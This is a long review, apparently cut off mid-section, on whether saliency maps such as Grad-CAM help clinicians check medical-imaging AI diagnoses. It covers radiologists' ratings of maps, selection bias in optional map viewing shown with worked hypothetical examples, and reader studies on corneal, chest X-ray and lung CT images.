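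Models can also use quite different evidence to reach the same correct answer. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes four models that all answered a question about an X-ray correctly. The MedGemma models relied mainly on the area around the left shoulder and collarbone, which contained metal hardware, while the Gemma 3 models relied on vaguer evidence spread across the image.

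### What radiologists' ratings measure

Many studies skip these tests and report only what doctors think of the maps. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) reports both test results and doctors' opinions. Distal myopathy is a group of inherited muscle diseases, and the model is designed to detect it on MRI scans. It combines two convolutional networks, one for the whole image and one for local detail. The saliency maps come from the attention gate that joins the two networks, so they are related to CAMs but are not plain Grad-CAM.

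Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers with one to nine years of experience, assessed five maps. They described maps as "very broad and generic" and complained that red areas extended beyond the muscle or covered only part of the disease. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

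The measurements support many of these complaints. On average, only 30% of the highlighting fell inside a senior radiologist's outline of the disease. The researchers also blurred each image step by step, once starting with the areas the map marked as most important and once with the least important. If a map is faithful, blurring the most important areas first should damage the prediction much sooner. The difference was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the order hardly mattered. The researchers caution that this kind of test may not be sensitive enough, but the result gives no reason to think the maps were faithful.

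Yet the model classified about 95% of the scans correctly. The radiologists may have been right to distrust the maps, but if they had rejected the model's diagnoses for that reason, they would have discarded many correct ones. The study did not measure how well the radiologists diagnose the disease on their own.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. For one map, 80% of the highlighting lay inside the senior radiologist's outline, but none lay inside the outline that one of the seven drew on the same scan. The Hyderabad readers preferred the model that did worse on overlap, perhaps because its maps were broader, whereas breadth was a main complaint about the muscle maps. The tasks differ enough that both groups may have been right, but their opinions don't support a general rule about how a good map looks.

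The seven radiologists did not rate maps from right and wrong diagnoses separately, so even unanimous praise would not have shown that the maps help doctors check a diagnosis. An average template would probably get fairly good ratings on typical patients, because it would mark the place where doctors expect the disease. It would get the same ratings when the AI diagnosed the disease in a healthy patient. To measure a benefit, researchers have to check doctors' diagnoses with and without the map against the correct answers.

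## How residents and experts consult maps when viewing is optional

Some diagnostic software shows its heatmap only when the clinician asks for it, and logs of these requests could help show whether maps are useful. In one reported pattern, residents open the map often and are right less often when they do, whereas experts seldom open it and are right more often than residents when they do. This pattern is best treated as a hypothesis, because most records of optional viewing count requests for the AI's whole output, not for the map alone, and few link those requests to accuracy.

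The pattern, if real, could arise even if the maps had no effect, provided that clinicians opened them on their harder cases. It therefore doesn't show that maps mislead residents or that experts know better how to use them.

### A map with no effect

Suppose a resident diagnoses 100 cases, 60 easy and 40 hard. She gets 90% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones right, whether or not she looks at a map. She opens the map in all 40 hard cases and in 20 of the easy ones.

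She opens the map in 60 cases and gets 40 of them right (22 hard and 18 easy), or 67%. In the other 40 cases, all easy, she gets 36 right, or 90%. Her accuracy is 23 percentage points lower with the map, although the map has not changed any of her diagnoses.

A hypothetical expert is right in 98% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones, again with or without a map. She opens the map in only 15 cases, all of them hard, so her accuracy with it is 85%, compared with the resident's 67%. The resident opens the map four times as often and is less accurate with it, purely because the resident finds more cases difficult and is worse at diagnosing them.

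The choice of cases can also hide a real effect. In the next table, the resident makes the same choices, but the map changes her accuracy in the hard cases.

| Effect of the map on the resident's hard cases | Accuracy with the map open | Accuracy with the map closed | Accuracy over all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowers accuracy from 55% to 45%** | 60% | 90% | 72% |
| **None** | 67% | 90% | 76% |
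| **Raises accuracy from 55% to 65%** | 73% | 90% | 80% |

In all three rows she does much worse with the map open. The first two columns would match only if the map made the hard cases as easy as the easy ones. A hospital that saw only the bottom row's viewing log might remove a map that prevented wrong diagnoses in four of every hundred patients.

If experts were more accurate in cases where they opened the map than in their own other cases, a preference for opening it on hard cases could not explain the difference, because that preference lowers their accuracy with the map. In the invented example, the expert is right in 85% of the cases where she opens the map and about 94% of those where she leaves it closed. Experts who were more accurate with the map might still be opening it on easy cases, for example to illustrate a report.

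### Which cases prompt clinicians to open the AI's output

The clearest evidence that clinicians consult AI more on hard cases comes from prostate MRI. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, asked nine radiologists and urologists to read 250 scans each. The readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before deciding whether to open the AI's results. The less confident they were, the more often they opened them (a correlation of −0.64). Their confidence averaged 4.7 when they left the results closed, which senior radiologists in particular tended to do.

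Two other radiologists rated how conspicuous the lesions were. The readers consulted the AI in 97.2% of cases with the least conspicuous lesions, 93.6% of those in the middle group and 86.4% of those with the most conspicuous lesions. Wu and colleagues report an overall rate of 91.13%, but their count of 2,163 out of 2,250 readings gives 96.1%. The lower figure fits the three rates better. By either figure, the readers consulted the optional tool in more than 90% of readings.

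The AI software in this study outlined possible lesions on the scan and estimated the risk of cancer. The published examples also include a heatmap with a probability attached, though the researchers do not call it a CAM. A reader who opened the AI results may have wanted only the risk estimate, so the study is good evidence about when clinicians want help but weak evidence about when they want a map.

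It also shows why adjusting for difficulty afterwards may not work. A statistician could compare viewed and unviewed cases that were equally hard. For the invented resident's easy cases, this gives the right answer, because her accuracy is 90% with or without the map. For her hard cases, no such comparison is possible, because she always opened the map. The prostate readers nearly did the same, leaving the AI closed in only 2.8% of cases with the least conspicuous lesions. Those few cases were probably unusual too, because a reader who declines help with a faint lesion may already have spotted it.

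Residents are similarly keen to get help. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied eight radiology residents, four in their first year and four in their third, who scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The residents graded each of six lung regions from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 18. Scores counted as more accurate the closer they were to a consensus score from five radiologists. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with AI always on display.

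The residents clicked the button in 70% of cases. This opened a panel with the AI's six scores, its confidence in each and an explainability map, so the 70% doesn't measure how often they looked at the map. When Savardi and colleagues asked afterwards what the residents had looked at most, most named the scores and the confidence values. Only one had mainly used the map. Yet on average the residents gave the map 5 out of 7 for helping to build trust in the AI. They may have found it reassuring to have a map available even if they rarely studied it.

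This experiment comes closest to testing the residents' half of the pattern, but its results do not confirm that half. Residents' scoring errors did not differ significantly between cases where they had requested AI and cases where they had not. With 50 X-rays and eight residents, there were only about 280 readings with AI and 120 without, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is also unclear which cases the residents found hard. According to the results section, they requested AI more often for X-rays with mild to medium disease than for the most severe ones, but according to the discussion, they preferred it for more severe cases. The results section seems more reliable because it refers to a plot of the requests. If it is right, severity is a poor measure of difficulty, since a faint haziness may be harder to grade than a lung that is almost entirely white.

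The residents' response to AI errors is more relevant to verification. The radiologists who set the standard considered errors of up to 2 points in the total score acceptable. When the AI's error was slightly larger than this, the residents' errors rose about as fast as the AI's. When it exceeded 3 points, their errors levelled off, averaging 2.88 points when AI was optional and 2.75 when it was always visible. Residents may have accepted moderate mistakes and noticed glaring ones. But an X-ray that is difficult for the AI may also be difficult for a resident working alone, and nobody scored the same X-rays without AI for comparison. The nearly equal averages give no sign that having to ask for the AI made residents better at catching its worst errors.

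*Computer-aided diagnosis of chest X-ray for COVID-19 diagnosis in external validation study* (Miyazaki, Ikejima and colleagues, 2023) is an older experiment that used real Grad-CAM maps. Eight radiologists with 5 to 20 years of experience sorted 180 X-rays into normal, COVID-19 pneumonia and other pneumonia. The AI was a convolutional network from the EfficientNet family. In one session they saw only the X-rays. In the other they also saw the network's probability for each category, and could consult Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, if they were unsure about those probabilities. They had learned to interpret the maps beforehand and practised on 168 other X-rays.

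Under this arrangement, the cases where clinicians open the maps will almost certainly differ from those where they don't. A radiologist consults the map when the probabilities seem doubtful, so her accuracy in those cases will probably be lower whatever the map shows. The map also does little to resolve that doubt, because Miyazaki and colleagues rescaled each one to its own minimum and maximum, which removes the information about how strong the evidence was.

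The radiologists' average accuracy was 69.6% without the AI and 72.3% with it, slightly below the network's 73.3% alone. The improvement was significant only for telling COVID-19 from the other two categories. On that task, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.720 to 0.765 for the five senior radiologists and from 0.707 to 0.756 for the three junior ones. These gains are almost equal, but they reflect the combined effect of the probabilities and the maps. They are also weak evidence about residents, because even the least experienced participant had five years in radiology.

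Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI for chest X-rays every day and 10 specialists who developed medical AI. Participants said that less experienced readers relied on the AI more readily, while highly experienced ones mainly used it to confirm what they already thought. One radiologist with 28 years of experience said that newly graduated doctors were more likely to trust the AI's output without question.

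This agrees with the hypothesis, but none of the interviewed radiologists was a resident. They had 5 to 33 years of experience, so their comments about beginners were mostly senior doctors' opinions of their juniors. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also did not show them any AI output or record what they did with it. The prostate study supports the claim about experts somewhat better, because its senior radiologists skipped the AI more often and gained little from it. Their area under the ROC curve rose from 0.89 to 0.90, while that of general radiologists with under five years of prostate MRI experience rose from 0.76 to 0.85.

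### Reading first and opening the map later

It may matter more when a clinician opens a map than how often. A dentist who reaches her own conclusion before switching on an overlay can compare the two, whereas switching it on immediately lets it guide her search. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, tracked the eye movements of 22 experienced dentists looking for tooth decay on X-rays. Each dentist examined 20 images and could switch an AI overlay on and off for ten of them, chosen at random. The overlay coloured the areas where a detection network had found decay or a filling, so it was not a CAM.

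On average, the dentists first switched the overlay on after 47 seconds, about 44% of the way through the task, and kept it on for about 24% of their viewing time. Castner and colleagues conclude that the dentists used the AI as a second reviewer, to check findings they had already made. This seems right for the average dentist, but the timing varied widely (a standard deviation of 32 percentage points), and the researchers show one example of a dentist who switched the overlay on early and left it on for longer than usual.

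All of the dentists used the overlay when they had the option. This doesn't fit well with the idea that experts seldom open maps, though there were no trainees to compare them with. Some dentists activated the overlay about once per image on average and others almost 20 times, a difference that would not appear in a log that recorded only whether they had opened it.

Residents can be just as inclined to wait. *Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for diagnosing wet age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, on scans of the retina. Its heatmap shows the attention of a vision transformer trained to focus on the places where retina specialists looked, so it is not a CAM and does not simply show what mattered to the diagnosis. Ten ophthalmology residents read 15 eyes without the heatmap, 15 with it and 15 more without it.

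The residents formed an impression first and then switched on the heatmap. Their accuracy was 93% before the heatmap was available, 89% while it was available and 90% after it was removed. They were no faster while they had it. After its removal, they read 28% faster than in the first block, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain some of this, since the blocks always came in the same order. In a later experiment with eight residents, which combined the heatmap with a written draft of the findings, one resident disliked seeing the overlay at the start: "my first instinct was to click off the overlay". Residents can evidently use a map as a check, at least in a quiet experiment where they know they are being studied.

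Several of the Thai radiologists said they look at the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then return to the X-ray to compare. Many wanted a heatmap they could switch on and off over the original image. Some experimental evidence supports their preference. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on AI more when they saw explanations before making their own assessment.

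Reading first also helps clinicians decide when to view the map, as a calculation with the invented resident shows. Suppose the AI is right in 85% of cases and the resident, on her own, is right in 76%. Suppose also that there are only two possible diagnoses and that the AI's mistakes are independent of hers. In 1,000 cases, she and the AI disagree 318 times, and the AI is right in 204 of those. When they agree, they are right about 95% of the time, so there are few errors left to find by viewing the map.

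Assume, as in the earlier example of a hundred invented cases, that the map looks implausible in 20% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. The expert is right in 92.8% of cases on her own. In 1,000 cases, she disagrees with the AI about 200 times, and the AI is right in only 61 of those.

| Chance that the AI is right when it disagrees with | Before opening the map | Map looks plausible | Map looks implausible |
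|---|---|---|---|
| **The resident** | 64% | 70% | 47% |
| **The expert** | 31% | 37% | 18% |

The resident should lean towards the AI's diagnosis when the map looks plausible and narrowly towards her own when it does not. Without her conflicting diagnosis, the AI's would probably still be right even if the map looked implausible. The expert should keep her own diagnosis in either case, so she has a sensible reason not to open the map unless it might direct her to something she has overlooked.

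The assumption of independent mistakes is generous because people and AI often misread the same blurred or unusual images, so agreement is less reassuring than 95% suggests. One of the Thai radiologists said of the AI, "If it flags the same area which I'm concerned about, then we're done." That is a reasonable way to get through a long list of X-rays, but a matching heatmap shows only that the AI and the radiologist flagged the same area. Both may have mistaken a harmless shadow for disease.

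### What clinicians look at when an overlay is on

How often a clinician opens a map is a poor measure of how much she uses it, because she may open it and hardly look at it. When the dentists had the AI option, they spent about 5.5 seconds per image looking at the panels around the X-ray, compared with 2.3 seconds without it. They shifted their gaze most often between the X-ray and the AI's written list of findings, rather than between the X-ray and the map of the teeth. In the eye-disease prototype, the residents' gaze matched the heatmap less closely while it was available than before. They may have been checking areas it didn't highlight, or they may have ignored it.

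Eye tracking can also show how an overlay affects clinicians' search when they can't choose whether to see it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (computer-aided detection), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with bounding boxes and once without. The researchers arranged the boxes themselves to be right about 80% of the time, and told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with that performance.

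When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues interpret this to mean that the radiologists found the nodule quickly and then verified it thoroughly. The result is encouraging because a marked region could stop doctors from looking elsewhere. However, the session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time may reflect unfamiliarity with the task.

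The averages also hide a large difference between the radiologists. Twelve X-rays showed no nodule but had a box around something harmless, such as a rib crossing or a nipple shadow. Two radiologists got all 12 right without boxes, and 11 and 10 right with them. The third got seven right without boxes and two with them. On X-rays with correctly boxed nodules, the third radiologist was right in 99% of cases and took a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 seconds for the other two. Accepting nearly every box would explain both the high accuracy when the boxes were right and the low accuracy when they were wrong.

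The three radiologists had 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, but the published results do not match the readers to their experience, so the hurried reader may not have been the beginner. Even if each reader's experience were known, one person at each level would not be enough to separate the effect of training from personal habit. The same problem affects any viewing log from a handful of residents and experts.

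### Separating the choice of case from the effect of the map

To measure how a map affects diagnosis, an experimenter has to randomize access to it. In each case, the clinician would record one diagnosis from the image alone and another after seeing the AI's answer. She would then say whether she wanted to see the map. The software would grant a random half of these requests, and she would record a final diagnosis whether or not she saw the map.

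Because the software grants requests at random, the cases where it grants the map and those where it refuses should be equally hard on average. The invented resident would ask for the map in 60 of every 100 cases. If the map had no effect, she would be right in 67% of those cases whether or not she saw it. If it raised her accuracy in hard cases from 55% to 65%, she would be right in 73% of the cases where she saw it and 67% of those where she was refused it.

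Randomising whether the button appears is simpler. The experimenter must then compare all the cases with a button, including those where the clinician ignored it, with all the cases without one. With the helpful map, the resident's accuracy would be 80% with the button and 76% without. She opened the map in 60% of the cases with a button, so dividing the 4-point difference by 0.6 gives an average benefit of 6.7 percentage points in the cases where she looked. This assumes that the button has no effect when she doesn't open the map.

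The dentists took part in a similar trial, in which a randomly drawn slip of paper decided whether each X-ray came with the AI option. According to Castner and colleagues, access to the AI made the dentists better at detecting decay without making them worse at recognising healthy teeth. This is good evidence that the AI as a whole helps. Measuring the effect of the overlay alone would have required showing the AI's written findings to the dentists without the overlay too.

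The recorded answers also show which diagnoses the map changed. In a real viewing log, the final diagnosis alone doesn't show whether a resident who got a case wrong after opening the map already had the wrong diagnosis before opening it.

Such an experiment would have to be large. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 67% and 73% requires about 740 requests in each group, or 1,480 in total. The resident would make that many in roughly 2,500 readings, slightly more than the whole prostate study included. The expert, who asks for the map in only 15 cases out of 100, would need almost 10,000. Researchers can avoid needing so many readings by displaying the map automatically in a random half of cases, but they would then mostly measure how experts respond to maps they would not have chosen to open.

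## Experiments comparing AI predictions with and without a map

In most experiments on maps, researchers decide when a map appears, so clinicians cannot save it for their hardest cases. If clinicians see only the medical image when there is no map, the comparison measures the effect of the whole AI system, because the map comes with a diagnosis. To isolate the map's effect, researchers need a prediction-only control, in which clinicians see the AI's prediction without a map.

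Suppose a resident diagnoses 76% of cases correctly on her own and 84% with the AI's prediction and a map. If she would have reached 83% with the prediction alone, the map added 1 percentage point. If she would have reached 86%, the map lowered her accuracy by 2 points, although a comparison with unaided reading would still show a gain of 8.

### Fungal infections of the cornea

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) made both comparisons in one experiment in *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*. Fungal keratitis is an infection of the cornea that can cause blindness, and confirming it with a culture takes several days. A confocal microscope can show the fungus's thread-like hyphae sooner, but reading the images takes experience. The researchers collected 1,089 images from 17 eyes with fungal infections and 18 with bacterial ones, and asked nine ophthalmologists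 whether each image showed hyphae. The AI was ResNet-101, a convolutional network that was 96.5% accurate.

Each ophthalmologist read a third of the images unaided, a third with the AI's probabilities, and a third with the probabilities and two maps, an ordinary Grad-CAM and a sharper variant called Guided Grad-CAM. Each level of experience had three readers, and each of the three read a given image in a different condition. The conditions therefore covered the same images, and nobody could remember an image from an earlier reading because each reader saw it only once.

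| Readers | Unaided | AI prediction | AI prediction and maps | Difference the maps made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third-year residents** | 80.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% | +1.7 points |
| **Ophthalmologists with over 5 years' experience** | 91.0% | 94.1% | 94.8% | +0.7 points |
| **Corneal specialists with over 10 years' experience** | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.1% | +0.2 points |
| **All nine** | 89.4% | 93.3% | 94.2% | +0.9 points |

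The prediction alone made the residents 8.3 points more accurate, and adding the maps raised the gain to 10 points. The difference is about six more images read correctly per resident. Xu and colleagues conclude that maps improve on the prediction alone, but their significance tests for accuracy compare each kind of help only with unaided reading. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the residents' about one time in five, by a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent. The real uncertainty is greater, because many images came from the same eye. All three groups did slightly better with the maps than with the prediction alone, which is mildly encouraging, but the experiment does not establish that the maps helped.

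Xu and colleagues suggest that maps exposed the AI's false alarms by highlighting meaningless areas. They do not separate the results by whether the AI was right, but their figures allow a partial check. On the 567 images without hyphae, the residents raised about 15 fewer false alarms with the maps, while the AI itself raised only about ten. Even if the residents had accepted all ten without the maps and rejected all ten with them, about five of the avoided false alarms would have been on images the AI classified correctly. At least part of the improvement, if it was real, therefore came from the residents following correct predictions more often.

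The residents rejected correct predictions more often than they accepted wrong ones. With the prediction alone, they were wrong in 11% of readings, while the AI was wrong on 3.5% of images. Because the task was yes-or-no, they must have rejected a correct prediction in at least 7.5% of readings. With the maps, that minimum fell to 5.8%. Even then, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI.

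The maps may also have saved some time. Residents spent longer on each image with the prediction than without it, and adding the maps reduced that time. Both differences were only just significant.

### Lung lesions on chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran a much larger test, with 113 radiologists in the United States. They randomly assigned each radiologist to see either an AI score alone or the same score with a heatmap. All of them assessed the same 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. The score ran from 0 to 100, and the radiologists were told that a score below 90 meant the AI suspected a lesion. By this rule, the AI found five of the seven lesion cases and raised three false alarms, so it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

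The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions. It was 79.1% for radiologists with the score alone, 83.8% for those with the heatmap, and 82.2% for the AI on its own. Ordinary accuracy, worked out from the published figures, was about 71% and 79% for the radiologists and 90% for the AI. Radiologists with the heatmap therefore did slightly better than the AI on balanced accuracy but fell well short of it on ordinary accuracy. The results differ because these radiologists found more of the lesions than the AI but raised many more false alarms, and balanced accuracy gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much weight as the 43 without.

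The radiologists who saw the heatmap and those who did not both identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. On healthy X-rays, the false alarm rate was lower with the heatmap, falling from about 32% to 23%.

Radiologists followed the AI's correct predictions more often with the heatmap than without it (82.1% against 72.4%), but they overruled its wrong predictions less often (50.8% against 57.7%). Their agreement with the AI was therefore 9.7 points higher when it was right and 6.9 points higher when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on nine X-rays out of ten, the extra agreement added about 4.4 correct answers per radiologist and removed about 0.3. Most of this benefit would have appeared even if the heatmap had only made radiologists more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

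The fall in correct rejections is less certain than the rise in correct acceptances, because it depends on only five X-rays that the AI got wrong. Testing more than a hundred radiologists can show quite precisely how people respond to those five, but five other X-rays that the AI got wrong might have had different maps and led to a different result.

Senoner and colleagues did not tell the radiologists how accurate the AI was. If those without the heatmap had known that the AI was right on 90% of the X-rays, they might have followed it more often, and some of the heatmap's advantage might have disappeared. Telling radiologists the AI's accuracy would be a much simpler way to get the same benefit.

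The radiologists had an average of 13.5 years of experience, so the result mainly concerns experts. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for experience, but they gave no separate figures for beginners. Both groups spent only about ten seconds on each X-ray, which left little time to study a map.

### Pneumothorax, with the prediction first and the map second

*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) tested far fewer readers, but on many more AI errors. A radiologist with over ten years' experience, a fourth-year resident and a first-year resident diagnosed 160 chest X-rays with the help of a vision transformer. They decided whether each X-ray showed a pneumothorax after seeing it with the AI's prediction, then decided again after also seeing a map. The map was a Grad-CAM for 70 X-rays and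 an artificial map for 20. For the other 70, it was a TMME map, which combines the transformer's attention across several layers.

The AI was wrong on 70 of the 160 X-rays, missing 40 pneumothoraces and raising 30 false alarms, which is far more errors than in ordinary use. On the full dataset, it detected 83% of pneumothoraces and correctly cleared 81% of the other X-rays. The high share of errors makes the experiment a better test of checking the AI's diagnoses, but it also makes the experiment's average accuracy a poor guide to everyday practice.

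The readers gave 337 correct answers out of 480 with the prediction alone and 342 after seeing the maps. All five additional correct answers were detections of a pneumothorax. The next table uses the published counts to separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. In the table, "correct" means that the clinician's own diagnosis was correct.

| | AI right, prediction only | AI right, with map | AI wrong, prediction only | AI wrong, with map |
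|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lung lesions (Senoner and colleagues)** | 72.4% correct | 82.1% correct | 57.7% correct | 50.8% correct |
| **Pneumothorax (Wollek and colleagues)** | 80.7% correct | 81.9% correct | 56.7% correct | 57.6% correct |

In the pneumothorax experiment, readers gave three more correct answers out of 270 after seeing the maps when the AI was right, and two more out of 210 when it was wrong. A second look at the same X-ray could easily produce five extra detections without a map. But readers may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, so showing the map second could also have hidden a benefit. Wollek and colleagues conclude that the maps improved the readers' sensitivity, but five answers are too few to support that, and they themselves call the study exploratory and make no claims of statistical significance.

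Better maps made little difference to the diagnoses. TMME did better than Grad-CAM on every technical test, including tests of faithfulness. Yet readers with TMME detected only three more pneumothoraces than before (86 of 135, up from 83), and readers with Grad-CAM detected no more than before. Both kinds of map marked the disease poorly. Averaged over different cut-offs, 16% of the area that TMME highlighted lay inside the outline of the pneumothorax, compared with 11% for Grad-CAM.

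The researchers made 20 artificial maps, ten from specialists' outlines, which were nearly perfect, and ten from random patterns. These could have shown how much an ideal map would help, but the results table puts all 20 in one category. Readers judged the maps useful in 19 of 30 votes for the ten pneumothoraces that the AI had found, and in 4 of 30 votes for the ten that it had missed. Most likely, the near-perfect maps went with the right predictions and the random maps with the wrong ones, although the results section describes all 20 as based on outlines. If so, map quality and AI accuracy changed together, and the votes cannot show which mattered to the readers.

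Votes on the real maps are also hard to interpret because a map that accompanies a wrong prediction might seem useful whether it exposes the mistake or makes it convincing. Readers found Grad-CAM useful in 46% of votes when the AI was right and 30% when it was wrong. For TMME, the figures were 48% and 46%. The readers said afterwards that the maps had helped them see how much the model relied on chest tubes. This knowledge is valuable, but it barely improved their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

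Even before the maps appeared, the readers detected 77% of the pneumothoraces that the AI had found and only 41% of those it had missed. The researchers suspect that wrong predictions biased the readers. This is plausible, but the missed cases were probably also harder to see, and the study had no unaided readings to separate the two effects. The researchers do not report results by experience level, but with only one reader at each level, such results would mostly have reflected individual habits.

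### A rise to 99.9% on lung CT

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more impressive result. Three board-certified radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, so each radiologist went from about 30 errors to about one. They also read about 25% faster.

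Nady and colleagues do not state whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions in either round. If the first round was unaided, as seems likely from the description, the gain includes the effect of learning what the AI had predicted. The radiologists could have learned this from the maps alone if maps for suspected cancers looked different from the others. The model was right on 905 of the 912 images in its test set, and the reader study probably used the same images. If so, a radiologist could have improved from 96.7% to 99.2% by copying the model's predictions without checking them.

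Memory could account for much of the rest. The maps always came in the second round, and the researchers don't mention a break between rounds or a change in the order of the images. The test set had 38 images from each of only 24 patients, so by the second round a radiologist would have seen every patient dozens of times. Familiarity alone tends to make people faster and more accurate. Familiarity could not have had this effect in the keratitis experiment, where nobody read an image twice, or in the lung-lesion experiment, where different radiologists worked with and without the heatmap.

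The maps may still have helped. All seven of the model's errors in the test set were missed cancers, and a radiologist with an accuracy of 99.9% must have recognised most of them. But she may have recognised them in the first round too, and Nady and colleagues do not report the results for those seven images.

### Müller's review and the need to know where to look

These differing results raise the question of whether a map's usefulness depends on the task. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications, found in a literature search in February 2024. The review included only studies that tested maps from a real neural network on images and measured how well people performed, not just their opinions of the maps. It set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis of performance.

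Only six of these studies used medical images. At least 62% tested lay people, and about 9% tested experts in the subject of the images. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 57% of the studies.

Of the 47 studies that compared showing a map with showing no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could report all three results. They don't measure how large the effects were.

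The type of task explained much of the variation. In some studies, people judged the AI, for example by predicting its answer or checking whether it relied on an irrelevant feature. Maps helped most consistently with finding such biases. In other studies, people classified the images themselves, as doctors do, and maps seldom helped. They did not make lay people better at estimating ages from faces or specialists better at spotting mines on sonar images, and they usually did not improve medical diagnoses.

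Müller argues that a map helps when the task depends on knowing where the important features are. When people already know where to look, or cannot tell what the features mean, a map adds little. For example, people estimating someone's age can find the wrinkles without help but do not know how many years to add for them. When an AI confuses two similar species of fox, its maps look much the same whichever species it chooses. By contrast, one type of map helped experienced chess players choose a move, because it drew their attention to the relevant positions on the board. Two other types made them play worse by highlighting too many positions or too few.

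By this reasoning, maps should be well suited to finding small lesions. Research on older detection systems supports this, since people find targets more easily when a marker is in the right place. But Müller could not check this for saliency maps. The review had to exclude the relevant studies because they did not separate the effect of the map from that of the AI itself.

The effect of AI errors also depended on the task. Maps helped people judge the AI mainly when its prediction was wrong, but helped them classify images only when it was right. Müller cites a 2019 experiment by Sayres and colleagues on diabetic eye disease, in which maps improved diagnosis when the disease was present but led doctors to diagnose it in healthy eyes. A clinician who checks an AI diagnosis does both tasks at once, but classifying the image is closer to her responsibility to the patient.

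People often seemed to pay little attention to what the maps showed. Badly distorted maps usually did not make people less accurate, and in one experiment well-placed maps made them agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. This fits the lung-lesion results, in which agreement rose in both cases.

Müller's explanation is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about what each task demands of people, which Müller inferred from the published descriptions. Müller acknowledges that other researchers might classify the tasks differently. Such an explanation can easily fit results that are already known, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

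The keratitis and pneumothorax experiments are not among the 68 studies, and Senoner and colleagues published theirs after the search. Maps clearly helped only with lung lesions, although they should have helped with all three tasks, since each involves finding something in a particular place. Even for lung lesions, the heatmap reduced false alarms on X-rays without lesions but did not improve detection. The residents' small improvement on corneal images was similar, with about 15 fewer false alarms and only three more correct detections. If maps worked mainly by showing people where the disease was, the gains should have been in detection.

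The fall in false alarms has at least two possible explanations. The map may have led readers to a suspicious shadow that they could then dismiss, or it may have made the AI's correct negative results more convincing. Readers would be checking the AI's diagnosis only in the first case, and the published results aren't enough to tell the two apart.

The later research includes one good example of maps helping people catch errors, but it comes from a factory. In a parallel experiment, Senoner and colleagues asked 48 workers at Siemens to inspect 200 images of circuit boards. As with the radiologists, everyone saw the AI's score, and a random selection of workers also saw a heatmap. The heatmap marked where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Workers with the heatmap followed correct predictions more often (98.6%, against 93.5%) and overruled wrong ones more often (96.9%, against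 86.4%). As with the chest X-rays, the AI was wrong on only about five images.

The workers saw a picture of a faultless board beside each board they inspected, so they could compare the area the heatmap highlighted and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks at the highlighted area may find only a faint shadow, and she has no picture of the same patient's healthy lung to compare it with.

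## Marked regions on chest X-rays when the advice is right and when it is wrong

Two linked experiments tested how physicians respond to a diagnosis that comes with a marked region on a chest X-ray. Radiologists wrote the advice and drew the arrows or boxes, and the researchers presented these as the output of an AI system. Neither experiment used CAMs or a working AI model. Both used the same eight patients.

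The results show how a marked region affects a doctor's willingness to accept a diagnosis, and the effect is probably similar for CAMs. They are much less informative about whether a CAM can expose a mistake, because a radiologist who draws a box to support a wrong diagnosis puts it somewhere sensible, whereas a CAM may highlight the shoulder or the air outside the body. The marks also didn't come from a model, so there was no way to test whether they faithfully showed what a model had used.

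Doctors may also find boxes more convincing than heatmaps. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate both from 1 to 5. Boxes scored 3.67 for being understandable and 3.36 for speeding up diagnosis, while heatmaps scored 2.73 and 2.06. Participants also made more wrong diagnoses with heatmaps than with any other format. However, each format came with only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis, so the X-rays with heatmaps may have been harder to diagnose.

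### Correct advice with and without arrows

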